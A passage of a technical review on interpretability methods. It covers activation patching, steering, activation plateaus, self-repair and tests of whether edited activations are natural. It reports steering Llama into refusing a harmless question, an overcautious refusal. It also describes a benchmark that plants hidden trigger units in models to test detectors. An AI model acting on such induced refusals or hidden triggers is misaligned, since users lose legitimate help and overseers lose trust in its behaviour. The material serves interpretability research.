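A training objective that rewards a larger effect will favour such directions. In the copying network, the most effective direction has 2.08 times the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Patching along it from a run with an input of 5 would change the output from 1 to about 9.3, when the right answer is 5.

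Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS with its usual objective, which rewards a higher probability for the intended answer, had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead, its effect differed from that target by a median of 3.0%.

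In six smaller models, the usual form of DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Their total fell by three-quarters when Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention patterns fixed, so these patches seem to work largely by changing what the model attends to.

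These results are strong evidence that the size of a learned effect depends on the training objective and can't by itself show how much a model uses a direction. But a direction with an excessive effect isn't necessarily wrong. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 could represent the order of the names and still exaggerate that order's influence. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect doesn't show whether a direction is right either, since many different directions can have an effect of the same size. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison leaves open whether to call such effects illusions.

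### Training patches to look natural

Instead of limiting the size of the effect, Grant and colleagues try to keep the patched states close to natural ones. They use what they call the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch is meant to change one variable, the hypothesis specifies what value every variable should have afterwards. Some natural inputs already produce states with those values, and their average, *t*, becomes the target. For a patched state *p*, the loss is

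½|*p* − *t*|² − ½cos(*p*, *t*)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss is lowest when the patched state equals the target. Grant and colleagues multiply it by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual DAS objective.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues then tried a version that applies only to the directions DAS identified as causal, without the usual objective. They tested it on artificial data with ten classes arranged in a grid. The distance along the two meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9%.

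The new loss also helped on classes that were not used to learn the directions. Across 30 training runs, patches that diverged more from natural states were less accurate on these new classes, and divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used three different objectives, so part of this relationship may reflect other differences between the objectives.

The targets are averages because the hypothesis specifies only some of what a state contains. Many natural states have the right values for the named variables but differ in everything else, and none of them is the one correct result. Averaging removes those other differences. Using a random matching state as the target each time wouldn't entirely avoid averaging, because the mean of a set of states is the point with the lowest average squared distance to them. For the language model, the dataset contained few matching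 states, so Grant and colleagues generated a matching example for each patch, and the targets there may have been single natural activations.

The matching states in the artificial data formed tight clusters, which suits averaging. In Grant and colleagues' toy network, however, averaging the class-A states would produce a target that the network doesn't classify as class A. A hypothesis that distinguished the two kinds of class-A state would avoid this problem, because each target would then be a natural state, but a researcher would have to know about the distinction before training. Grant and colleagues also caution that bringing patched states closer to natural ones reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

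## How later layers treat an altered state

Making a patched state look more natural changes only what goes into the next layer. The effect on the output also depends on the later layers, which can shrink, enlarge or offset the edit.

When an edit adds a vector Δ to the residual stream, the next layer receives the altered state, so its output changes too. If that change is roughly *c*Δ, the edit becomes (1 + *c*)Δ after the layer. If *c* is −0.2 in every layer, 11% of the edit remains after ten layers. If *c* is +0.1, the edit grows to 2.6 times its original size. Real layers also change the edit's direction, and *c* depends on the edit's direction and size.

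Each outcome invites a different mistake:

| What later layers do | What a researcher might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Absorb the edit, so the output stays the same | The model doesn't use the information that the edit changed |
| Pull the state into a natural region | The inserted state had the meaning that the output suggests |
| Amplify the edit | The edited direction matters a lot in ordinary runs |
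| Compensate for a missing component | The component contributed little |

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them towards random targets without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and then they changed quickly. A 40-degree rotation moves an activation by 68% of its length. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, the predictions began to change immediately. The region around a natural activation where predictions barely change is called an activation plateau, and the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found along straight paths are the same effect.

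Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about error correction. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. Later layers would then need to suppress small changes. In the comments, a reader suggested a simpler explanation: a well-trained model should respond similarly to similar inputs, so small changes around natural activations shouldn't matter much, but nothing in training makes the model steady elsewhere. Heimersheim replied that this explains why such plateaus would be useful but not how the layers produce them.

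#### A correction to the 2024 results

The same report also found that moving towards another natural activation changed the output sooner than moving towards an artificial one. This seemed to show that models are especially sensitive to meaningful directions.

Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from an activation *x* to a target *y* is *y* − *x*, so moving along it removes some of *x* as well as adding some of *y*. They instead tried the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves *x* out. These directions changed the predictions less, and the effect was about the same whether the two activations were natural or artificial. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the second finding.

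In the original comparison, both kinds of direction were computed by subtracting *x*, so the subtraction alone doesn't explain why natural targets had a larger effect. But the natural targets' advantage nearly disappears in the fairer test. The plateau finding compares starting points instead of directions, and the note doesn't retract it.

The new baseline also helps explain why replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than a completely random shift of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim found that shifts along differences between activations usually change the predictions about as much as the reconstruction does, although this varied by layer. Completely random shifts are too weak a control because the model is unusually insensitive to them.

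#### Where plateaus arise

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) followed interpolated activations through GPT-2 Large. The plateaus formed gradually, as each layer flattened them a little and sharpened the boundary between them.

A simple formula shows how small effects can build up in this way. Let *t* be the position between two natural activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces *t* with 3*t*² − 2*t*³. This moves points slightly towards the nearer end. A point at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer and 0.03 after five, while a point at 0.6 reaches 0.97 after five. Together, the five layers act almost like a sharp threshold at 0.5, although each layer's effect is gradual.

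Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the components responsible for the plateaus by fixing the outputs of either the attention layers or the MLP layers at their averages over the whole path. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect, while fixing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus. Those averages may be unnatural states themselves, but inserting them can't explain the loss of the plateaus, because the plateaus survived when the attention outputs were fixed in the same way. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model without LayerNorm. However, that version started as an ordinary GPT-2, so its MLPs could have taken over something that LayerNorm used to do.

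#### Sensitivity to feature directions

The error-correction theory predicts that a model will respond more to a change in one feature than to an equally large change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations in an early layer and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, which is the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the model crosses a threshold.

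For two perpendicular directions with plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂, they also tested mixtures. If φ sets the proportions of the mixture and α is its plateau-breaking angle, they fitted the exponent *p* in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^*p* + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^*p* = 1

When *p* is 2, mixtures have no disadvantage. When *p* is larger, you have to push further along a mixture to leave the plateau. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, an even mixture needs a sine 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large, which is 5% larger when *p* is 2.3, 12% when *p* is 3, and 41% when *p* is infinite.

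In Gemma 2 9B, the median exponent *p* was 2.30 for directions that represent concepts such as gender or a programming language, each built as a difference of averages. For differences of averages with no shared concept, it was 2.02, so averaging and subtracting don't raise *p* by themselves. As the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, *p* fell steadily to about 2.

The result was consistent across models and settings, but 2.3 is only slightly above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher, because the directions they used only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, *p* was 3 to 3.4, and it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

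Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that models learn, with broad basins around natural activations, instead of error correction. Or the model might correct errors without using fixed feature directions, for example by moving activations back to a curved manifold. Preliminary experiments also found directions with a high exponent *p* that didn't behave like features, so a high *p* isn't enough to identify a feature.

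### Natural and synthetic activations

Finlayson and colleagues studied the regions around natural activations using circles. For an activation *x*, they chose a direction *u* of length 1 at right angles to it and followed the path

|*x*| (cos θ · *x*/|*x*| + sin θ · *u*)

The circle is centred on the origin, so every point on it has the same length as *x*. The points were passed through one or more layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models to measure norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is how fast the output moves as θ changes. The layers squeeze neighbouring states together where speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

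Around natural activations, norm growth was modest, with much higher growth further round the circle. At several layers, the natural activation sat on a small peak within this low-growth region. The researchers then tried three kinds of synthetic activation:

| Kind | How they made it | What it has in common with natural activations |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | Random direction, with a random length | Mean and variance of length |
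| Shuffled | Each coordinate comes from a different natural activation | Mean and variance of each coordinate |
| Gaussian | Random draw from a bell-shaped distribution | Mean and covariance |

Norm-matched activations fell outside the low-growth region. The other two kinds fell inside it but usually missed the small peak.

The earlier scores of 0.965 to 0.997 for telling natural and Gaussian activations apart by norm growth are AUROCs. An AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation grew more in norm than a randomly chosen Gaussian one. The scores come from the best layer in each model. At the last layer tested, they were 0.478 for Qwen, 0.555 for Llama and 0.742 for OLMo, so a researcher who checked only that layer might have thought the Gaussian activations were natural.

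Pairs of activations also helped distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones. On a circle through two natural activations, speed was low near each one and high in between, a pattern the researchers call a velocity barrier. Pairs of synthetic activations usually shared one low-speed region. The height of the barrier separated natural pairs from shuffled and Gaussian ones with AUROCs of 0.938 to 0.996. This difference appeared only over several layers. In some of these experiments, the researchers removed the preceding text, which put even the natural activations in an unusual context, but norm growth looked similar with the text left in.

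Matching the mean and covariance of natural states doesn't make a state natural. Suppose the natural states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is at the centre, and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance puts only about 15% of its points within 10% of the correct radius. The rest fall further inside or outside the circle, where there are no natural states.

The missing barriers could also mislead a researcher. If later layers make two different synthetic states more alike, the outputs may be nearly the same, and the difference between the states will seem irrelevant, even though the same difference between two natural states might have changed the output.

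#### States built from autoencoder features

Combining features from a sparse autoencoder is a more careful way to build a synthetic state. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, replacing each feature in a natural activation with another that is active about equally often. In a second version, they also preserved how closely each feature's direction aligned with the strongest feature's.

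They first moved natural activations towards these states in small steps and recorded where the final-layer activation changed fastest. The average was step 41 for natural targets, 43 for the second version, 50 for the first, and 52 for Gaussian targets, so by this test the second version was close to natural. But when they moved away from the synthetic states instead, the plateaus were weaker than those around natural activations.

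The first test has the weakness that Lee and Heimersheim identified, because it computes every direction by subtracting the starting activation. The targets were also at different distances, and the gap between the two synthetic versions narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues adjusted for that. The plateau test is the better guide here, and none of the synthetic states fully passed it.

### Steering from one basin to another

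Finlayson and colleagues describe the low-speed regions as attracting basins and suggest that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and helpful answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction. Moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The activations of the following tokens also fell in that basin without being steered.

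If this account is right, a fixed steering strength will sometimes stop short of the target basin and sometimes overshoot it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering a Llama model from English to Chinese with a difference of centroids. For each activation, they calculated speed along the steering direction and chose the strength that put the altered state at the lowest-speed point of the next basin. They didn't steer if the only other basin was in the opposite direction, which often meant the output was already Chinese.

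The table gives the share of most likely next tokens in each category, for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from general web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Not Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
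| Set by basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Set by checking the output | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The basin method beat the tuned strength without needing any examples of successful steering. It closed about 41% of the gap in Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the best strength for each activation on web text, but only 9% on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that basins are related to the model's output, but weaker evidence that steering works by crossing between them. The comparison doesn't include another rule that adapts the strength to each activation, and such a rule might do just as well.

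Because the growth of synthetic activations approaches the natural rate over several layers, Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that the model moves these activations towards natural regions. But growth is a single number, and a state can end up in a natural region unrelated to the prompt.

### Correction between neighbouring layers

Some correction happens even in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern appeared only later in training.

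When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of it back. The correction was selective. Of the fifty most prominent directions in a layer's contribution, which accounted for a little over 15% of its variance, many had a *c* near −1 in the next layer, which cancels them completely, and others had a *c* near 0.5, which enlarges them by half.

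This could explain why steering often needs such large vectors. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction began to weaken once they more than doubled a layer's contribution, so a strong vector may succeed partly by exceeding what the next layer can cancel. A researcher who tried only a weak vector might conclude that its direction has no role in the model. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test steering directly. They found no such correction in GPT-2, which has clear plateaus, so plateaus must have at least one other cause.

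### Self-repair after ablation

When researchers ablate a component, later components often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) uses a toy model to show that the output can stay the same after ablation for two different reasons. Suppose one component writes *x* and a later one adds *f*, giving *x* + *f*. If *f* always equals −*x*, the later component erases the signal, and the result is zero with or without *x*. If *f* is normally zero but supplies the missing value when *x* is removed, the later component is a true backup.

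In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair across ordinary text by ablating one attention head at a time. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

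Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. If *S* and *S*′ are the lengths before and after, the change in the right word's score is approximately

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5. If the ablation shortens the stream by about 2%, the score falls by 0.51 but gains 0.30 from rescaling, for a net loss of 0.21. This gain occurs without any other component responding to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. They warn that many cases of self-repair may be side effects of unnatural states, though they had first assumed it was purposeful.

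#### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of what looks like repair is the release of opposition that was already present. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

They then set these neurons to a range of values, measured by λ, which is +1 at the neuron's own value, −1 at its value for the other statement, and 0 halfway between. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to λ between −1 and +1. Of those 68, 52 had a negative slope, so they opposed the neuron's signal in ordinary runs and opposed it less as it weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the responses at two intermediate values with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.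 A backup that switched on only after the signal disappeared would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

The scale also shows how an ablation can push a model towards one answer rather than only remove information. If a neuron outputs 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, setting it to the mean of 5 gives a λ of 0. Setting it to zero gives a λ of −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one, which is a strong push towards "false" in both cases. Later components then respond to that push, and a researcher could mistake their response for repair of a missing signal.

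This is good evidence for counterweights in one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Backups also seem to exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for components whose removal matters much more once the main ones are gone, and recovers the known backup heads in the IOI task. Testing each component separately can make these backups look irrelevant. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both effects in one experiment. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the suppressing heads almost stopped opposing the answer.

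### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also recover through the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability but began to describe body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering continued.

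Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures miss any recovery that happened without one.

Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, even if it detects nothing unusual in its activations. When given the beginning of an off-topic answer, the unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison (2% to 3%).

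Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Text after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance, while steered text after an equally long on-topic passage scored 30.4. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement. But they took the corrected answers only from successful restarts and didn't select the comparison texts that way, so the difference is probably exaggerated. Switching off 26 autoencoder features reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features didn't reduce it, which is better evidence for an internal contribution.

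Someone who read only the final answers might underestimate what the steering had done. This kind of recovery could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could equally weaken steering meant to make the model safer.

### Whether recovery makes unnatural states safe to use

The optimistic view that later layers correct whatever a researcher inserts is reasonable for small errors. If moving a natural activation by two-thirds of its length in a random direction has little effect on the output, then rounding, slight reconstruction errors and the mere fact that no prompt produces a state are unlikely to matter much.

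But an edit that stays on a plateau leaves the output unchanged. Researchers usually report interventions that do change the output, so plateaus don't make those interventions more trustworthy. Plateaus also make negative results hard to interpret, because an edit can have no effect either when the model doesn't use the information or when the edit is too small to leave the plateau.

With basins, a state that leaves one natural region may settle in another. This is often good enough for controlling a model, but explaining one is harder because the layers between the edit and the recovery have already processed an unnatural state. If a researcher edits layer 16 and the state looks natural again by layer 28, attention in the layers between may have passed information from the unnatural state to later tokens, and the recovery doesn't undo that.

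When a component is ablated, recovery usually hides part of its effect. The hidden amount varies so much between tokens that no fixed correction factor can restore it. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit requires only a rough division into important and unimportant components, and that the most important ones usually stand out even after partial recovery. Ablation is most likely to miss borderline components and those that later layers replace completely.

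## Tests for whether an intervention can be trusted

When an intervention changes the output as intended, researchers still have to check whether the model produced that output in its usual way. Some tests measure how typical the altered state is where it is inserted, and others measure what the later layers do with it. Tests of typicality are easier to run and more common, but they did badly in a benchmark where researchers knew the mechanism behind every success. Testing for reachability doesn't separate harmful edits from harmless ones, because almost all edits of both kinds fail.

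### How typical is the state?

The quickest check compares the length of the altered state with the lengths of natural activations. It detects oversized steering vectors and heavy averaging, but a vector of the right length can point in any direction. A few coordinates can also dominate the length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every model examined so far has a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical one, concentrated at a single token position. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If one coordinate is 8,000 and the rest are around 1, replacing all the others with noise of similar size would hardly change the length.

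#### Distance to the nearest real activation

Another common measure is the distance from the altered state *v* to the closest activation *x*ᵢ in a reference set:

minᵢ |*v* − *x*ᵢ|

Very large coordinates distort this measure too. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in one layer of the language model XLNet, straight-line distance effectively depended on a single dimension.

The closest real activation may also have a different meaning. In the video model of a car from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the activation curve folds back on itself, so two distant positions of the car can have neighbouring activations. Straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.06 with distances along the fitted output curve.

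For averages, the main problem is that points in high-dimensional space are nearly all far apart. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in 300 dimensions, where most pairs are about 25 units apart and none are closer than 20. A point slightly nearer the mean than the others becomes the nearest neighbour of many of them, although it is still far from all of them.

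An average is much nearer the mean than any real activation. For the same 300-dimensional distribution, the typical distances are:

| State | Distance from the mean | Distance to a randomly chosen real activation |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 17.3 | 24.5 |
| Midpoint of two real activations | 12.2 | 21.2 |
| Average of 100 real activations | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Real activation plus a random vector of the same length | 24.5 | 30.0 |

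The measure would flag the last state, which resembles strong steering. But it rates the midpoint and the average as more natural than a real activation. If the reference set includes the two activations used to compute the midpoint, the midpoint is rated even more natural, because each of them is only 12.2 units away.

#### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance deals with the oversized coordinates by measuring how far a state is from the mean in standard deviations, with allowance for correlations between coordinates. If μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

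*D*(*v*) = √((*v* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − μ))

The mean gets a score of zero, which misleadingly suggests that it is perfectly natural. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In a bell-shaped distribution with *d* dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √*d* standard deviations away from it.

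A test of typicality should therefore flag states too close to the mean as well as those too far from it. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) makes the same point about outlier detection. With 4,096 dimensions, a real activation should score about 64, the midpoint of two independent activations about 45, and the average of 100 about 6.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags a patched activation if *D* is above 2. But the average of *D*² over the activations used to fit μ and Σ equals the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 in the models Nadaf tested. Unless the code rescales the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every real activation.

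The library then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score, and pernicious otherwise. A successful intervention is meant to have a large effect, so the library would label it pernicious whenever the state is unusual, even if the effect came from the model's normal mechanism.

The formula also assumes that natural activations follow a bell-shaped distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the vectors inside many image classifiers vary in length far more than this assumption allows. Short vectors then get low scores whatever produced them, so the test often misses even blank, single-colour images. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before fitting consistently improved detection across 44 models. The same step makes sense for transformers, because the next layer receives a rescaled vector anyway, but they tested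 only image models.

#### Distance from a local plane

If natural activations lie near a curved surface, a small patch of it should be almost flat. Grant and colleagues take the nearest neighbours of each real activation *x*ᵢ and find the plane that captures at least 95% of their variation. If *P*ᵢ projects onto the directions in that plane, the distance is

minᵢ |(*I* − *P*ᵢ)(*v* − *x*ᵢ)|

This counts only movement away from the surface, not along it. But a tangent plane extends forever, while the surface curves away from it. If the surface is a circle, every point outside it lies on a tangent, so the smallest distance to any tangent is zero no matter how far out the point is. Using only the plane at the nearest real activation avoids this problem.

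The method also needs many neighbours. Thirty points span at most 29 dimensions, so in a space with thousands of dimensions the plane may account for little of the distance. The measure then behaves much like distance to the nearest neighbour.

Grant and colleagues also measure how well a weighted sum of a state's neighbours, with weights that add up to 1, can reproduce that state. This is a poor test for averages, because giving two neighbours a weight of one half each reproduces their midpoint exactly.

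#### Comparing whole sets

For two sets of *N* states, the earth mover's distance pairs each altered state with a different natural one so as to minimise the average distance within pairs:

min over pairings of (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*₍partner of *i*₎|

Two samples from the same distribution are still some distance apart. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) shows that even in 20 dimensions this distance shrinks extremely slowly as the samples grow. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) analyses the rate, which depends on the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. If that number is 20, halving the distance takes roughly a million times as many samples. A distance between altered and natural states therefore means little without a baseline distance between two sets of natural states,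 such as those Grant and colleagues and Luo and colleagues report.

The distance between two sets of activations also doesn't depend on which activation goes with which prompt. If a researcher shuffles a thousand real activations among a thousand prompts, the set is unchanged and the distance is zero, although nearly every prompt now has the wrong activation. The distance can also be small when a few states are very unusual, because it is a single number for the whole set. Grant and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest distance for one of their plots, but note that the distance didn't necessarily match how different the states looked when plotted.

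### A benchmark with planted pathways

None of these measures can be checked directly in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows which interventions succeed through hidden pathways. So in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen added their own hidden pathways to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The experiments used two tasks. In the agreement task, a model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention alters the residual stream at one token and succeeds if the model switches to the other answer.

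Each planted unit computes

ReLU(*u*·*x* − *b*)

where *x* is the vector that a later MLP layer receives at the last token, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is slightly higher than the largest value of *u*·*x* on any benchmark prompt. The unit's output is therefore exactly zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes *u*·*x* above *b*, the unit switches on and can affect the answer. Half of the directions were ones in which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention could trigger them by overshooting. The other half were directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

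Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and connected them to the answer in four ways:

| Pathway | What the planted units do when active |
|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly to the output |
| Hijacked | Drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer |
| Distributed | Drive 64 such neurons |
| In-range | Drive 128 neurons, but never beyond the values each normally takes |

To test whether a success depended on a planted pathway, the researchers turned the pathways off and repeated the intervention. If the answer switched back, they counted the original result as a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, differences between averages at up to five times their normal strength, and directions learned by DAS.

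#### Scores below chance

Liu and Chen then tested whether each distance could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success lies further from natural activations than a random genuine one. On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour and local-plane distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and pathways. Neither distance exceeded 0.62 on either task.

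A score of 0.5 would mean that the distance is no better than chance at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. A score of 0.21 means that the wrong-mechanism success is the closer of the two in 79% of pairs, so a researcher who discarded the most distant states would mostly discard genuine successes.

Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones. Suppose an intervention must move the state by 6 units to change the answer through the natural mechanism, but a planted unit can change the answer after a move of only 3. Moves of 3 to 6 units then succeed only because of the planted unit. Longer moves would succeed without it, so they count as genuine even if the unit is also active. Every wrong-mechanism success is therefore closer to natural activations than every genuine one,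 and the AUROC is 0.

If this explanation is right, the low scores depend partly on how easily the planted units switch on. A real hidden pathway that needed a long move would produce the opposite pattern. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and looked for cases where the pathways supplied over half of the margin between the two answers, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.53 to 0.84. So distance contains some information about hidden pathways, but much less about which successful interventions to trust.

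Reversing the measure wouldn't solve the problem, because its direction varies. On the agreement task, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.20 to 0.26 in Qwen but 0.54 to 0.62 in Pythia-6.9B. Mahalanobis distance was also inconsistent, scoring from 0.28 to 0.82.

Grant and colleagues proposed a test that also measures behaviour. It subtracts the altered state's projection onto a local plane of natural activations, then adds the remainder to other natural activations. The divergence counts as harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance. In a small artificial network, the test achieved a good AUROC of 0.87 among successes, but in the language models its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. One likely reason for the low scores is that the test uses only the part of the state outside the plane, so it can miss a pathway triggered by going too far in a natural direction.

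### Confining later units to their natural ranges

Liu and Chen's own test, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, measures how much of a decision depends on unusual activity in later layers. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every MLP neuron after the edited layer at the last token, leaving out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the new answer and its margin over the other answer.
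3. Repeat the intervention, but limit each later neuron to its recorded range for the new answer. Do this one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the results of the limits before it.
4. Subtract the new margin from the old one and divide by the typical margin on natural prompts. If the margin grew, the score is zero.

Suppose a natural run typically favours its answer by 4 points. An intervention makes the model favour "she" by 5 points, but limiting the later neurons to their ranges reduces the margin to 1. The score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, which means that unusual activity supplied 4 points, as much as the typical margin in a natural run.

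In Grant and colleagues' toy network, unit 1 ranges from 0 to 0.25 on the two natural class-A states, unit 2 ranges from 0 to 0.5, and unit 3 is always 0. The flip that came entirely from unit 3 disappears when unit 3 is limited to 0. The other flip survives because unit 1's output of 0.25 is within its range, even though an unusual input produced it. The test therefore can't detect an unusual input when the unit's output is normal.

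The table compares this test with the nearest-neighbour distance. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, which push individual units outside their natural ranges. All scores are AUROCs computed only on successful interventions.

| Model and task | Nearest neighbour, visible | Range test, visible | Range test, in-range | Projection and range test, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
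| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
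| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The range test scored 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways in every model. A high score is almost guaranteed for silent pathways, because the test switches off any unit whose natural range is zero, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. The hijacked and distributed pathways are a better test, because they act through neurons that are active in ordinary runs. A version of the range test that limited only the rarely active neurons scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on these pathways.

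The test should also measure an effect on the decision, because later activity can be unusual without affecting the answer. When Liu and Chen measured only how unusual the later activity was, the scores on visible pathways ranged from 0.57 to 0.94.

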